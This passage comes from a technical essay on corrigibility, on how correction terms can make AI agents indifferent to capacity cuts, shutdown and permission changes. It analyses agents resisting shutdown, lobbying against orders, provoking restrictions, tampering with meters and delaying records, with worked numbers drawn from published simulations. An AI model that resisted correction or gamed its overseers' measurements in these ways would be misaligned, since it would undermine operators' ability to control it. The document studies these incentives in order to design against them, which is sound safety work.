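The level values have to be finite. If an agent earned 10 points an hour forever without discounting, both values would be infinite and their difference would be undefined. Armstrong's construction also needs finite values, so he assumes either a last step or bounded rewards with a suitable discount. At a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, 10 points an hour forever is worth 1,000 points. Discounting also makes the timing of the payment matter. At a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a payment of 60 that arrives one step late has to be raised to about 66.7 to have the same effect.

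The agent must also be able to observe its level. Armstrong can relax this condition for reward functions, since an agent that is unsure of the switches can maximise the average of the possible functions, weighted by their probabilities. Enforced capacity can't be averaged in this way. If an agent is equally likely to have all its computing time or 40% of it, a job that needs the average, 70%, will fail half the time.

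Both values must come from the agent's own estimates, even when these are wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke make this point about all their methods, and Armstrong repeats it for the case of many changes. The agent's choices depend on what it expects to lose. If it expects to lose 80 and the operators compensate it by only 60 because they think that is the true loss, it still expects to lose 20 overall and so has a reason to prevent the cut.

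Designers also can't add a separate reward or penalty for the change itself. Suppose they deduct 5 points for every intervention to discourage whatever leads to one. Both level values count only what happens after the deduction, so the difference between them doesn't restore the 5 points, and the agent still has a reason to avoid interventions.

People's reactions to a change can also affect the compensation, as Holtman found in a second version of his factory simulation. People there order the agent to switch from petrol cars to electric ones. If they see it keep building petrol cars for about three steps, they attack the factory and disable the equipment for making them. The corrected agent obeys the order, so the attack never happens. But V_p, the value of continuing under the old reward function, comes from an imagined future in which the agent ignores the order and the attack happens,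 which makes the compensation smaller. The agent lobbied to delay the order at lobbying powers from 0.4 to 0.8, but not at 0.3 or below, or at 1.0 or above. Holtman was looking for ways to suppress the remaining incentive, but thought it unclear whether this could ever be done fully in practice.

The same problem can arise with capacity. After a cut to 0.4, V_1(h) describes an agent that still works at full capacity despite the order. If the model predicts that the operators would respond by unplugging the server, V_1(h) is too low, and the agent has a reason to delay the order. A possible remedy is to calculate V_1(h) as if the operators had approved full capacity.

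Even when all these conditions hold, the agent may provoke a restriction to learn something from it. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the principle that extra information never has negative value for an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. Suppose the query agent has two draft replies and ten hours left. One draft would resolve all 100 queries and the other only 50, but the agent can't tell which is which, so it expects to resolve 75. Its operators know, and they will cut its level to 0.4 if they see it preparing to send the worse draft.

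The agent can therefore find out which draft is better by preparing either one where the operators will see it. If they do nothing, it has the better draft and expects 100. If they cut its level, it switches to the other draft, expects to resolve 40 queries and receives a correction term of 60. It expects 100 in both cases, so it gains 25 by provoking the operators. This gain comes entirely from the information, so the operators could remove it by telling the agent which draft is better.

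### Why both values need the same history

The 2015 correction by Soares and colleagues lets the agent manage the news because it averages the normal utility over only the cases where nobody presses the button. The same averaging would cause trouble with graded restrictions, since operators often restrict an agent because something has gone wrong, and the unrestricted cases will therefore tend to be the ones that went well.

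Suppose the query agent faces an ordinary day or a day with a network outage, each with a probability of one half. An outage halves what it can do at any level:

| | Value at level 1 | Value at level 0.4 | Correction at the same history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Outage | 50 | 20 | 30 |

If operators cut the level on half of all days at random, the agent expects 75 without a cut and 30 with one. The averaged correction is 45, so the agent's corrected value is 75 with or without a cut. But suppose the agent can arrange for the cuts to fall exactly on the outage days, perhaps by making each outage look like the agent's fault. Days without a cut are then ordinary days, worth 100, and days with a cut are outage days, worth 20. The averaged correction rises to 80 and the corrected value to 100, although the agent has done nothing about the outages.

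When the correction is computed at the same history, the agent gains nothing from this arrangement. An ordinary day is worth 100 and an outage day 50, with or without a cut, so the agent expects 75 no matter which days have cuts. Soares and colleagues note that, in settings with many actions and observations, the correction needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe two ways of calculating what an agent should expect if no shutdown instruction comes. The first is a conditional expectation, which averages over the situations in which no instruction happens to come, so it includes whatever those situations have in common. The second is a *causal intervention*, which stipulates that no instruction comes and leaves everything before that point unchanged. They use the first in their algorithm for utility indifference and the second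 in their algorithm for *causal indifference*, which Taylor proposed in 2016. Their result for the conditional version assumes that each instruction has some chance of coming, whatever the agent does, but their result for the causal version doesn't need this assumption.

The level value V_c(h) works like an intervention, because it keeps the actual history and sets the level. It is therefore defined even for a level that operators would never choose.

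### Gains that the payment does not cover

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can go wrong when the compensation only counts from the moment shutdown becomes possible. In his examples, an agent can receive a shutdown instruction in one situation, the *button state*. Its program forces it to obey, and it then receives what it would have expected to receive from that state onward if it had continued.

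The agent has a 10% chance of starting with a faulty reward function. In half of those cases, the fault leads to an outcome that loses the human 50 points unless someone shuts the agent down. This 5% risk lowers the human's expected score by 2.5 points, while the best possible outcome is worth only 2, so the human needs the shutdown to work.

Carey then gives the agent a way around the button state. If the detour slightly lowers the agent's utility, the agent goes through the button state and the human can shut it down. If the detour slightly raises its utility, the agent always takes it, and the human can no longer achieve a positive expected score. Carey considers a small gain as realistic as a small loss, because the agent might find another use for the hardware or computing power behind the shutdown button.

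The corrections for capacity levels have the same limitation. Suppose the software that meters the query agent's computing time uses enough of that time to resolve one more query. The agent expects a utility of 100 if it leaves the meter alone, with or without a cut, and 101 if it disables the meter. The correction doesn't remove this difference, because disabling the meter frees time for the extra query even if no cut is ever made.

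Carey also considers a larger correction term, equal to the reward the agent would have expected if it had avoided shutdown. This can make shutting down exactly as good as the best alternative, but then the agent's reward no longer determines what it does. Designers could have the agent defer to the human whenever two options are tied, but it would face a tie whenever it could shut down, so the human would make its decisions in all those situations. Carey does not solve this problem.

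### Why reward shaping is no substitute

The correction resembles *potential-based reward shaping*, a standard technique for helping agents learn faster. Designers assign every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, they add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its reward, where γ is the discount factor. When the discounted additions are summed over a whole run, all the potentials between the first and last cancel. If the final potential is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. Every plan from the same start therefore gains the same amount, so the best plan stays the best, even if that plan is to resist a restriction.

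This holds even if designers choose a potential that imitates a correction. Let the potential Φ be minus the level value in the query example, with no discounting. Φ starts at −100, and a cut to level 0.4 raises it to −40, so the agent receives 60 at the cut, the same amount the correction term would give. But the agent also receives shaping rewards in every later hour, as the remaining value falls to zero.

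| | Queries resolved | Shaping at the cut | Shaping afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Cut to 0.4 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 140 |

The agent would still give up as many as 60 resolved queries to prevent the cut. The correction term, by contrast, adds 60 only if the cut happens, so the total is 100 either way. Unlike shaping, the correction term can change which plan is best, as it did in Holtman's first car factory, where it stopped the lobbying.

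## Do the terms stay consistent across steps, resources and agents?

Operators who can choose any level will often change it more than once, and they may control several resources or agents. An agent then receives many correction terms, and if these are inconsistent, it could still gain from being restricted. For example, it might gain more from two small cuts than from one large cut to the same level. No published work seems to check this for capacity levels, but most of the answer follows from the formula for a single term.

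### One cut or several

Take an agent that can expect a reward of 100 at full capacity, 70 at half capacity and 0 when it is off. If the operators switch it off in one move, the correction is 100. If they cut it to half capacity and then immediately switch it off, it receives 30 for the first move and 70 for the second, which again makes 100. The value at half capacity enters once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels:

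C(c→c′; h) + C(c′→c″; h) = V_c(h) − V_c″(h) = C(c→c″; h).

Each correction is a difference between two expected values, as in Armstrong's general formula. If the operators make a cut and immediately reverse it, the two corrections therefore add up to zero. Corrections for any number of moves at the same history cancel in the same way.

If designers compared every restriction with the agent's initial full capacity, the agent would gain 30 from being shut down in two stages. It would receive compensation of 30 for the cut to half capacity and 100 for the switch-off, or 130 in total, instead of 100 for a single switch-off. It would therefore have a reason to misbehave just enough to trigger a partial restriction first.

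If this rule also deducts nothing when the operators restore capacity, the agent gains 30 from every cycle of restriction and restoration. When cycles take time, the agent gets less value from its work, but it can still gain overall. Suppose it has ten steps left, each worth 10 at full capacity and 7 at half, and the operators restrict it on every other step. It receives 30, 24, 18, 12 and 6 in compensation for the five restrictions, a total of 90, and earns 85 from its work. It ends up with 175, compared with 100 without any restrictions, so it has an incentive to alternate between alarming and reassuring its operators. Under the proper rule, the five restorations deduct 27, 21, 15, 9 and 3, which brings the total back to 100.

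Designers can test a proposed set of payments by adding them up around each cycle of moves at one history. If every cycle sums to zero, the payments must be differences between fixed numbers, one for each level. The number for a level is what the rule pays for a move from that level to level 0. These numbers needn't be the agent's level values. For example, a rule that never pays anything passes the test but doesn't remove the agent's incentive to resist a cut.

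### Restoring capacity later

When time passes between a cut and a restoration, the two corrections come from different histories and no longer cancel. They shouldn't cancel, because the agent has lost some reward in the meantime. For example, an agent with ten steps left might lose half its capacity at the start and regain it after five steps, in which case it loses reward during those five steps.

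| Event | Reward from work | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cut with ten steps left | | 100 − 70 = 30 |
| Five steps at half capacity | 35 | |
| Restoration with five steps left | | 35 − 50 = −15 |
| Five steps at full capacity | 50 | |
| Total | 85 | 15 |

The agent receives 100 in total, the same as it would have received without the cut. The first correction covers ten restricted steps because it is calculated as if the cut were permanent. Only five restricted steps take place, so the restoration takes back half of that correction.

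Fixed adjustments would not achieve this. Suppose the operators add 30 to the agent's utility for every cut and subtract 30 for every restoration, regardless of when they happen. These adjustments pass the cycle test at any single moment. But with five steps left, a restricted agent expects 35 if it stays at half capacity and 50 − 30 = 20 if the operators restore it, so it has a reason to resist restoration. An agent still at full capacity expects 50 without a cut and 35 + 30 = 65 with one, so it has a reason to provoke a cut.

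Scheduled charges can be wrong even if they shrink over time, because what the agent does during a restriction may change what full capacity is worth afterwards. If the agent shuts down some connections that it can't use at half capacity, the last five steps might be worth 40 instead of 50. A scheduled charge of 15 would then leave it with 30 + 35 − 15 + 40 = 90. A charge computed from the actual history would be 40 − 35 = 5, which brings the total back to 100. The operators still lose 10 points' worth of work, and the agent has no reason to care about that loss.

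### Tools that affect each other's value

Permissions often come as a list, but giving each tool its own correction term works only if the value of each tool doesn't depend on the others. For example, an agent might have an expected utility of 100 with both web access and code execution, 60 without web access, and 70 without code execution. Separate terms would compensate it by 40 for losing web access and 30 for losing code execution. How much utility it would lose without both depends on how it uses them.

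| | Tools work best together | Tools can replace each other |
|---|---|---|
| Value with neither tool | 50 | 10 |
| Loss when both go | 50 | 90 |
| Separate terms pay | 70 | 70 |
| Agent's total after losing both | 120 | 80 |

The agent might use the web to download data and then run code to analyse it. Once it has lost web access, code execution is less useful, so losing that too costs it little. Separate terms ignore this and overpay by 20, and the agent would rather lose both tools than keep them. If the agent could do most of its job with either tool, losing one would hurt much less than losing the second as well. Separate terms then fall short by 20, and the agent has a reason to hold on to its tools. In both cases the error is

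V(both) − V(without web) − V(without code) + V(neither),

which is 100 − 60 − 70 + 50 = 20 when the tools work best together and 100 − 60 − 70 + 10 = −20 when they can replace each other.

The remedy is to treat the whole list as one level and start each calculation from the combination of tools the agent currently has. When the tools work best together, the agent receives 40 in compensation for losing web access first, then 60 − 50 = 10 for losing code execution. In the opposite order, it receives 30 for code execution and 20 for web access. The compensation for each tool depends on what else the agent still has, but the total is 50 in either order.

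The original mistake can recur if a different team manages each tool. If both teams remove their tools in the same step, and each assumes the other tool is still there, the compensation they give again totals 70. The system has to apply such changes in sequence or treat them as a single change.

Ten permissions that are each on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, each needing its own value. The coding assistant described earlier, with about 40 tools, would have over a trillion. A single change uses only two of these values, and designers need fewer overall if they know something about how the permissions interact. If the ten permissions fall into two groups of five that don't affect each other, 32 values for each group are enough. If permissions interact only in pairs, 56 numbers are enough: one for the agent with no permissions, ten for the single permissions and 45 for the pairs. Someone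 would have to justify such an assumption for each kind of task, though, since web access and code execution might be independent in one job but completely dependent on each other in another.

### Restrictions on other agents

An agent that is indifferent to its own restrictions may still gain from preventing restrictions on another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars learn from experience and are rewarded for arriving quickly and penalized for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely despite the small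 penalty. Adam's car never disobeys him, but Bob's car keeps him from braking even when there is snow on the road and he badly wants to.

El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that a learning method that makes one agent safely interruptible may not do so for a group. They replace the original definition with one that requires only that agents keep exploring and that interruptions don't affect how they update their estimates. Agents that observe everyone's actions can meet this condition with an ordinary method such as Q-learning. Agents that see only their own actions can fail it even in a game with a single situation, because they learn how the others behave under interruption. The paper fixes this by telling the agents when an interruption happens and removing the affected observations before the agents learn from them. This seems better suited to brief interruptions than to lasting restrictions,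 because if operators held one agent at a low level for months, the others might have to discard months of experience.

Armstrong and Åslund's construction for repeated changes uses correction terms instead. In Armstrong's example, two racing cars train on a cold track with patches of ice for a race in the tropics. When a car skids, its controllers brake it remotely and compensate it so that it won't learn to avoid ice. Car 2 then discovers that it can win by forcing Car 1 onto the ice. Car 1 has no reason to resist because it is compensated, and it eventually learns to do the same to Car 2.

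Armstrong's solution is to give every agent a correction whenever any agent's settings change. A win is worth 1, and Car 1 has a 60% chance of winning against 40% for Car 2. If the controllers brake Car 1, they also replace its reward function with one that is always zero, so its expected reward falls from 0.6 to 0 and it receives a correction of +0.6. Car 2's expected reward rises from 0.4 to 1, so its correction is −0.6. Car 2 receives this correction even though its own reward function hasn't changed, because it would otherwise gain from the braking of Car 1.

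Agents that share a computing budget are in a similar position, and the level c can simply become a list of all their levels. Each agent i then has its own correction:

C_i(c→c′; h) = V_{i,c}(h) − V_{i,c′}(h).

Suppose two customer-service agents, A and B, each resolve five queries an hour and have ten hours left, so each expects to resolve 50. The operators cut A to two queries an hour, and the system automatically gives the spare computing time to B, so A now expects 20 and B expects 80. If only A receives a correction, B gains 30 from the cut and has a reason to get A restricted, perhaps by sending A requests that set off the operators' alarms. A correction of −30 for B removes that reason.

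The sign of B's correction depends on how the agents work together. If the spare computing time stays idle, B neither gains nor loses, and its correction is zero. If B relies on A to sort incoming queries, the cut might lower B's prospects from 50 to 35. B then needs a correction of +15, because it would otherwise have a reason to help A resist. Once B is indifferent to A's level, it also has nothing to gain by warning the operators when A misbehaves, so operators who want such warnings have to reward them separately.

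These values are harder to calculate for several agents than for one, because what B can achieve depends on what A will do, and A's best plan may depend on B's. Armstrong's proof requires a definition of several agents acting optimally at once, and he leaves the choice of definition open. One candidate is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. But El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that learning agents are generally not guaranteed to reach one, and a game can have several.

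When there is more than one equilibrium, the size of the correction can depend on which one the calculation assumes. Suppose the operators raise two agents from a level where each expects a utility of 20 to one where they can run large jobs on the same server. The server is faster in the morning, and if both agents use it at once, both jobs fail. In one equilibrium, A takes the morning and expects 70, while B takes the evening and expects 30. In the other, they swap. The correction for A is therefore −50 in the first equilibrium and −10 in the second. If the calculation assumes that A will get the morning but B takes it, A ends up with 30 − 50 = −20. That is 40 less than A expected before the change, so A has a reason to resist an increase in its own capacity.

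*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) reports other effects that are hard to predict from one agent alone. In its model, two agents can each act for themselves or let a human decide. The pair counts as corrigible only if the game has a single equilibrium and both agents defer to the human in it. When the agents were unsure whether their interests conflicted, in some cases an agent became more willing to defer as the human became less rational. These agents receive no correction terms and defer because they are uncertain about human preferences, so the result doesn't count directly against Armstrong's design. It does suggest that anyone who builds such a group should test the agents together.

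David Manheim raised a broader objection in the comments on Armstrong's post. He asked how designers could notice such interactions, and compared them to Goodhart effects, in which a measure stops being useful once someone optimises for it. Armstrong disagreed with the comparison, replying that standard indifference does exactly what it should and that mutual indifference "has to be specifically designed for." When Manheim suggested that a solution should help with other kinds of exploitation between agents, Armstrong asked whether the design in the post wasn't already such a solution.

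Manheim accepted that Armstrong's proposal was a step in the right direction, but he thought it assumed away some critical problems. Designers would need to know a great deal about all the agents, so an agent that joined later could break the indifference of those already there. He doubted that anyone could compute the rewards in a stable way if the rewards changed the policies they depended on. Designers who could compute another agent's reward function could also plausibly hijack that agent. Armstrong did not answer this comment.

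Suppose a third agent joins the shared budget and takes all the computing time that A loses. B now gains nothing when the operators cut A, but an outdated correction still subtracts 30 from its utility, which gives B a reason to protect A. Armstrong's post partly addresses this by allowing each agent to use its own probabilities and its own estimates of what the others will do. If B knows about the newcomer and calculates its values at the moment of the cut, its correction is zero, as it should be. The design can therefore handle newcomers only if the agents notice them and judge their effects correctly.

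Level values avoid the worry about stability because they contain no correction terms. But the futures they describe can still have several equilibria, and the correction terms do not select one.

### Whether the agent keeps its correction term

Consistent terms are of little use if the agent deletes them. Armstrong and O'Rourke remark that the agent loses nothing by doing so. This follows from their formula, which takes what the agent expected to earn without the change and subtracts what it will actually earn after it. The customer-service agent expects 100 at full capacity and 40 after a cut. If it will work properly after the cut, it earns 40 and the correction is 60, and if it will do nothing, it earns 0 and the correction is 100. Because it expects a total of 100 in both cases, it has no incentive before the cut to make sure that it will work properly afterwards or still have the reward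 function its designers gave it.

When their small adjustment, ε, is 0.01, the correction for an agent that will work properly is 100 − 0.99 × 40 = 60.4. The agent expects 100.4 if it works after the cut and 100 if it does nothing, so it would now give up as much as 0.4 of a query to keep its later behaviour intact. But it would give up just as much to bring the cut about. Both incentives equal ε times the later earnings, so raising ε strengthens both equally. If the agent earns nothing at its new level, as in a complete shutdown with no reward for being off, the adjustment has no effect.

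Holtman reached a more encouraging result, partly because his correction instead subtracts what an agent that follows the later reward function would earn, regardless of how the actual agent will behave. The level value V_c′(h) has the same feature, since it assumes that the agent does as well as it can. An agent that does nothing after the cut therefore receives 60 and earns 0, so its total is 40 less than if it had worked. Holtman proved that his agent has an incentive to protect the part of its reward function that applies after the button press, as long as there is some chance of a press.

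He also treats the reward function as part of the world, so that the agent can foresee what would happen if that function changed. The agent judges that future by its current reward function. If it deleted its correction, its later self would use resources to resist restrictions, which the present agent counts as a waste. Suppose the customer-service agent would give up 15 queries to block a cut after deleting the correction. It now expects 85 if it deletes the correction and 100 if it keeps it, so its reason to keep the correction is only as strong as the waste this would prevent. If resistance took no queries, it would expect 100 in both cases, and Armstrong and O'Rourke's remark would hold here too.

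Holtman tested this in his car factory by adding a creature that offers the agent free petrol cars if it drops its correction. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, then lobbied to delay the button press. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006, as expected when each petrol car is worth 2. He warns against making the penalty too large, because the agent might then put a lot of resources into defences against very unlikely events, such as a meteorite strike, and anyone could extort cars from it by threatening to alter its reward function, even if the threat wasn't very credible.

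The agent protects the behavior its reward function produces, but it can be indifferent to changes in the exact values. In one test, Holtman let it raise the reward for electric cars before the button press. It was indifferent to an increase from 1 to 1.5, because it would still build petrol cars at 2 each, but it avoided an increase to 2. To prevent gradual drift, he adds a tie-breaking rule that if several actions are equally good, the agent takes one that leaves its reward function unchanged. The rule gives the agent no reason to seek or avoid a restriction, but even the smallest advantage from changing the reward function overrides it.

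Holtman also scaled the whole correction to 0.9 of its normal size. The agent took more account of what would happen after the press, and it no longer built a second production line that nobody could stop. But it resumed lobbying in two of the steps before the press. For the customer-service agent, this scaling would reduce the correction from 60 to 54, giving the agent a reason to resist the cut. Armstrong and O'Rourke's adjustment with ε = 0.1 would raise it to 64, so the agent would have a reason to cause a cut.

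*Corrigibility Transformation* breaks the tie without pushing the agent in either direction. At each step the agent chooses whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives, and it receives a small bonus, δ, for choosing to accept. It gets the bonus even if no update comes, so it has nothing to gain by provoking one. But the method depends on letting the agent refuse without penalty, and operators who enforce a cut in computing time usually don't want to offer that choice.

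Holtman found another way for an agent to upset the balance, which he calls *virtual self-sabotage*. The correction subtracts the reward the agent could get after the press, so a lower estimate of that reward means a larger correction. In the simulation, he let the agent build a device that disrupts the production of electric cars if it recognises the later reward function in the agent's machinery. The device goes off only in the imagined future used to calculate the correction, because the real agent keeps its full reward function, corrections included. The agent built the device at every level of lobbying power Holtman shows, and lobbied for an earlier press to receive the correction sooner.

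His improved version calculates both values for an agent that still has the full reward function, so the device has no difference to detect. The same precaution would suit capacity levels. The imagined agent can keep its correction terms without affecting the values, because those terms add nothing to its reward while its level stays fixed.

All of these protections depend on the agent judging the future by its present reward function. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers a class of problems that includes a shutdown action and an action that permanently replaces the agent's later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any normal reward. It states that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements across the whole class if the agent maximises the function's discounted sum. An agent that counts the replaced rewards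 as real has an obvious reason to make the switch, and a correction term that only balances one level against another does not stop it. Holtman's agent would see no benefit in the switch itself, because the constant is worth nothing under its present reward function.

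## What happens at the boundaries between levels?

The correction terms described so far assume that the recorded level matches what the agent can do. But operators might record only a few levels while the agent's capacity varies smoothly, for example because its share of a busy server rises and falls with demand. The recorded level then changes only when capacity crosses a *boundary* between levels, and every capacity between two boundaries gets the same correction. No published work on utility indifference seems to cover this case, so the calculations for bands, jumps and misreadings are new.

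### Four bands

Suppose an agent's level value is 100x, where x is its actual capacity from 0 to 1. The operators divide the scale into four equal bands and give each band the value at its midpoint. An agent that starts at full capacity, worth 100, receives 100 minus the value of the band it ends up in. A capacity exactly on a boundary belongs to the band above.

| Band | Midpoint value | Correction | Corrected value at the bottom of the band | Corrected value just below the top |
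|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 112.5 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 87.5 | 112.5 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 87.5 | 112.5 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 112.5 |

An indifferent agent would have a corrected value of 100 at every capacity, but this agent has it only at the midpoint of each band. At x = 0.50, it expects 50 from its work and a correction of 37.5, for a total of 87.5. If its capacity falls just below 0.50, it still expects almost 50 from its work, but the correction rises to 62.5 and the total to about 112.5. The agent would therefore give up as much as 25 to get into the tighter band. It could get there by wasting a little of its computing time, or by misbehaving just enough for the operators to cut its capacity slightly.

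Inside a band, the agent instead has a reason to resist small cuts, because the correction is constant there and each extra hundredth of capacity is worth 1. At x = 0.62, its corrected value is 99.5. It would gain about 13 by rising to just below 0.75 or by falling to just below 0.50.

The agent can't gain the 25 repeatedly. If its capacity falls below a boundary and immediately recovers, it gains 25 and then loses it, because the corrections are still differences between fixed numbers. Falling through several bands doesn't help either, since the agent loses 25 in work for each band it passes through.

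Choosing a different point in each band does not change the gap. If the operators used the top of each band, the corrected value would be 75 at x = 0.50 and about 100 just below it, still a gap of 25. Using more bands reduces the gap. With n equal bands, neighbouring midpoints are 1/n apart, so the gap is 100/n, which is 10 for ten bands and 1 for a hundred.

The gaps are equal only because this value curve is a straight line. If the level value were 100x², four equal bands would leave gaps of 37.5, 25 and 12.5, from the highest boundary to the lowest. Operators would then want narrower bands near full capacity, where the curve is steepest.

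### From bands to slopes

As the bands become narrower, the correction for a small cut approaches the slope of the value curve times the size of the cut. For a larger cut from c to c′, the operators can add up these small corrections:

∫ V′(x) dx, taken from c′ to c, = V(c) − V(c′).

If the value is 100x, the slope is 100 everywhere, so the compensation for a cut from 1 to 0.4 is 100 × 0.6 = 60. If returns diminish, as with a value of 100x(2 − x), the slope is 200(1 − x) and the compensation for the same cut is only 36. This is correct because the value falls from 100 to 64.

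A slope can be easier to compute than two complete level values, thanks to a result in economics called the *envelope theorem*. Let f(a, x) be the reward from plan a at capacity x, so that V(x) is the reward from the best plan at that capacity. The theorem gives the slope of V as

V′(x) = ∂f/∂x, with a held at the best plan for x.

The operators can ignore how the agent would change its plan in response to a very small cut in capacity. Suppose an agent with capacity x chooses the size of a job, a, and earns 100(2ax − a²). Its best choice is a = x, which earns 100x², or 25 at a capacity of 0.5. The effect of a cut depends on whether the agent changes its plan.

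| Cut from 0.5 to | Loss with the old plan | Loss with the best new plan | Saved by replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.49 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

When the cut is a tenth of the size, replanning saves only a hundredth as much. For very small cuts, the saving is negligible compared with the loss.

Standard versions of the envelope theorem require the set of available choices to have convex and topological structure, which roughly means the agent can move smoothly from one choice to another. A software agent's plans seldom fit this description, since there may be nothing halfway between calling a tool and not calling it. *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Milgrom and Segal, 2002) proved that the formula holds for any set of choices, wherever the value curve has a slope. It also gave conditions under which the curve is *absolutely continuous*, which means that adding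 up its slopes gives the total change in value.

*The converse envelope theorem* (Sinander, 2019) states the condition that Milgrom and Segal used. Each plan's reward must be absolutely continuous in capacity, and a single function of capacity, with a finite integral over the whole range, must bound the size of the slope for every plan. A simpler condition is also sufficient: no plan's reward rises or falls faster than some fixed rate that is the same for all plans.

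Under this condition, the agent can still switch plans abruptly. Suppose one plan is worth 30 + 20x and another is worth 100x − 10. Both are worth 40 at x = 0.5, where the agent switches from one to the other. As x rises past 0.5, the slope changes from 20 to 100, but the value doesn't jump. If x is cut from 0.6 to 0.4, the agent receives 10 for the part of the cut above 0.5 and 2 for the part below. The total of 12 matches the fall in value from 50 to 38.

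However, slopes can add up correctly even when the agent plans badly. In an example from Sinander, an agent chooses a number between 0 and 1 and earns that number times t, where t represents capacity. The envelope formula holds whether the agent always chooses 1, which is best, or always chooses 0, which is worst. If the operators calculated slopes for an agent that did nothing at any level, every slope would be zero, and the slopes would correctly add up to a loss of zero. A capable agent would then receive no compensation for a cut that greatly reduces its utility.

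### When the value curve jumps

Suppose a tool is worth 10 to the agent at any capacity of 0.5 or more and 0 at any capacity below that, perhaps because it needs that much memory to start. The slope is zero on both sides of 0.5, so adding up the slopes gives a correction of 0 for a cut that loses the agent 10. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent any cut that crosses 0.5. It also has a reason to seek a restoration, because no correction offsets the 10 it would regain.

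The envelope theorem doesn't cover this case, because the reward from using the tool jumps at 0.5. The original correction term still works, since it subtracts one level's value from another's without using slopes. Suppose the rest of the agent's work is worth 100x at level x, and the tool adds 10 at 0.6 and nothing at 0.4. A cut from 0.6 to 0.4 then lowers the agent's value from 70 to 40. Subtraction gives the full loss of 30, but a calculation from the slopes gives only 20 because it misses the jump.

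Even without jumps, adding up the slopes can fail to give the total change. Some continuous curves rise from 0 to 1 although their slope is zero almost everywhere. For an ordinary task, though, a jump is the more likely problem.

Very narrow bands don't solve it either if a jump lies inside one of them. The operators use a single value for the whole band, but the true values just below and just above the jump differ by its size, J. The two errors therefore add up to at least J, so one of them must be at least J/2, however narrow the band is. For the agent with the tool, the true value is about 50 just below 0.5 and 60 at 0.5. If the operators use 55 for a band from 0.495 to 0.505, they are wrong by about 5 on either side of the jump, and any other number would be further off on one side.

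The agent's incentive is larger still. The correction is the same throughout the band, whatever number the operators choose, so the agent loses the full 10 if its capacity falls below 0.5. If a boundary lies exactly at 0.5, the correction compensates for the jump, because the upper band's value includes the tool and the lower band's value doesn't.

### When the record is wrong

The correction depends on the recorded capacity, but the agent's work depends on its actual capacity. Call the recorded capacity r. If the agent starts from full capacity and the operators compute each correction at the exact capacity on record, the agent expects

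V(x) + V(1) − V(r).

When the record is correct, V(x) and V(r) cancel, leaving V(1). If V(x) = 100x, an agent that works at 0.6 while the meter shows 0.5 expects 60 + 50 = 110 instead of 100. The agent gains whenever the record is lower than its true level and loses whenever it is higher. It can widen the difference by getting capacity outside the metered channel, as described earlier, or by lowering the reading without reducing its capacity.

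A button allows only one misreading of this kind, in which the record shows the agent as off while it is still working, whereas a dial can be misread this way at every setting above zero. With eleven levels, there are 55 pairs in which the recorded level is lower than the actual one. Operators would probably notice an agent that keeps working after they have switched it off, but a reading of 0.59 instead of 0.60 looks like ordinary measurement error. In the example, that error is worth only 1 to the agent, but it could affect many tasks.

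Random measurement errors can matter even if the readings are correct on average. Their effects cancel out when the value curve is a straight line, but not when it bends. Suppose the agent with diminishing returns, whose value is 100x(2 − x), works at a capacity of 0.5, which is worth 75. If a faulty meter is equally likely to show 0.4 or 0.6, the operators subtract 64 or 84, which is 74 on average. The agent gains 1 on average, so it prefers the faulty meter to an accurate one. An agent whose value curve bends the other way would prefer the accurate meter.

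Late records have a similar effect. If the operators restore the customer-service agent from 0.4 to full capacity with five hours left, it can resolve six more queries an hour, so the charge should be 30. But if the change is recorded an hour late, the operators calculate the charge with four hours left, and it is only 24. The agent therefore has a reason to delay the record of a restoration. It also has a reason to have a cut recorded promptly, because a cut from 1 to 0.4 with ten hours left earns it 60 if recorded on time and 54 if recorded an hour late.

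Bands give the agent less reason to tamper with the meter all the time, but more reason to do so when its capacity is near a boundary. With the original four bands, reading a capacity of 0.62 as 0.60 changes nothing, but reading 0.51 as 0.49 earns the agent 25. If its capacity is equally likely to be anywhere in the upper three bands, a reading that is 0.02 too low crosses a boundary 8% of the time. The average gain is therefore 2, the same as when the operators compute the correction at the exact recorded capacity.

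### How people respond to thresholds

Economists who study similar thresholds in tax systems call a jump in the total tax someone owes a *notch*, and a change in the rate on additional income a *kink*. The boundary between two bands is a notch in the agent's reward. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, measured how people responded to notches in Pakistan's income tax. Waseem's thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, includes a detailed version of the study.

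Pakistan charged each person a single rate on their whole income, and this rate rose at thirteen thresholds for self-employed people and at twenty for wage earners. At 500,000 rupees, earning one more rupee added 12,500 rupees to a self-employed person's tax bill and 5,000 to a wage earner's. A self-employed person who earned 500,000 kept 450,000, while one who earned 510,000 kept 446,250. Nobody who could adjust their income freely would choose to earn slightly more than the threshold, because they could work less and keep more.

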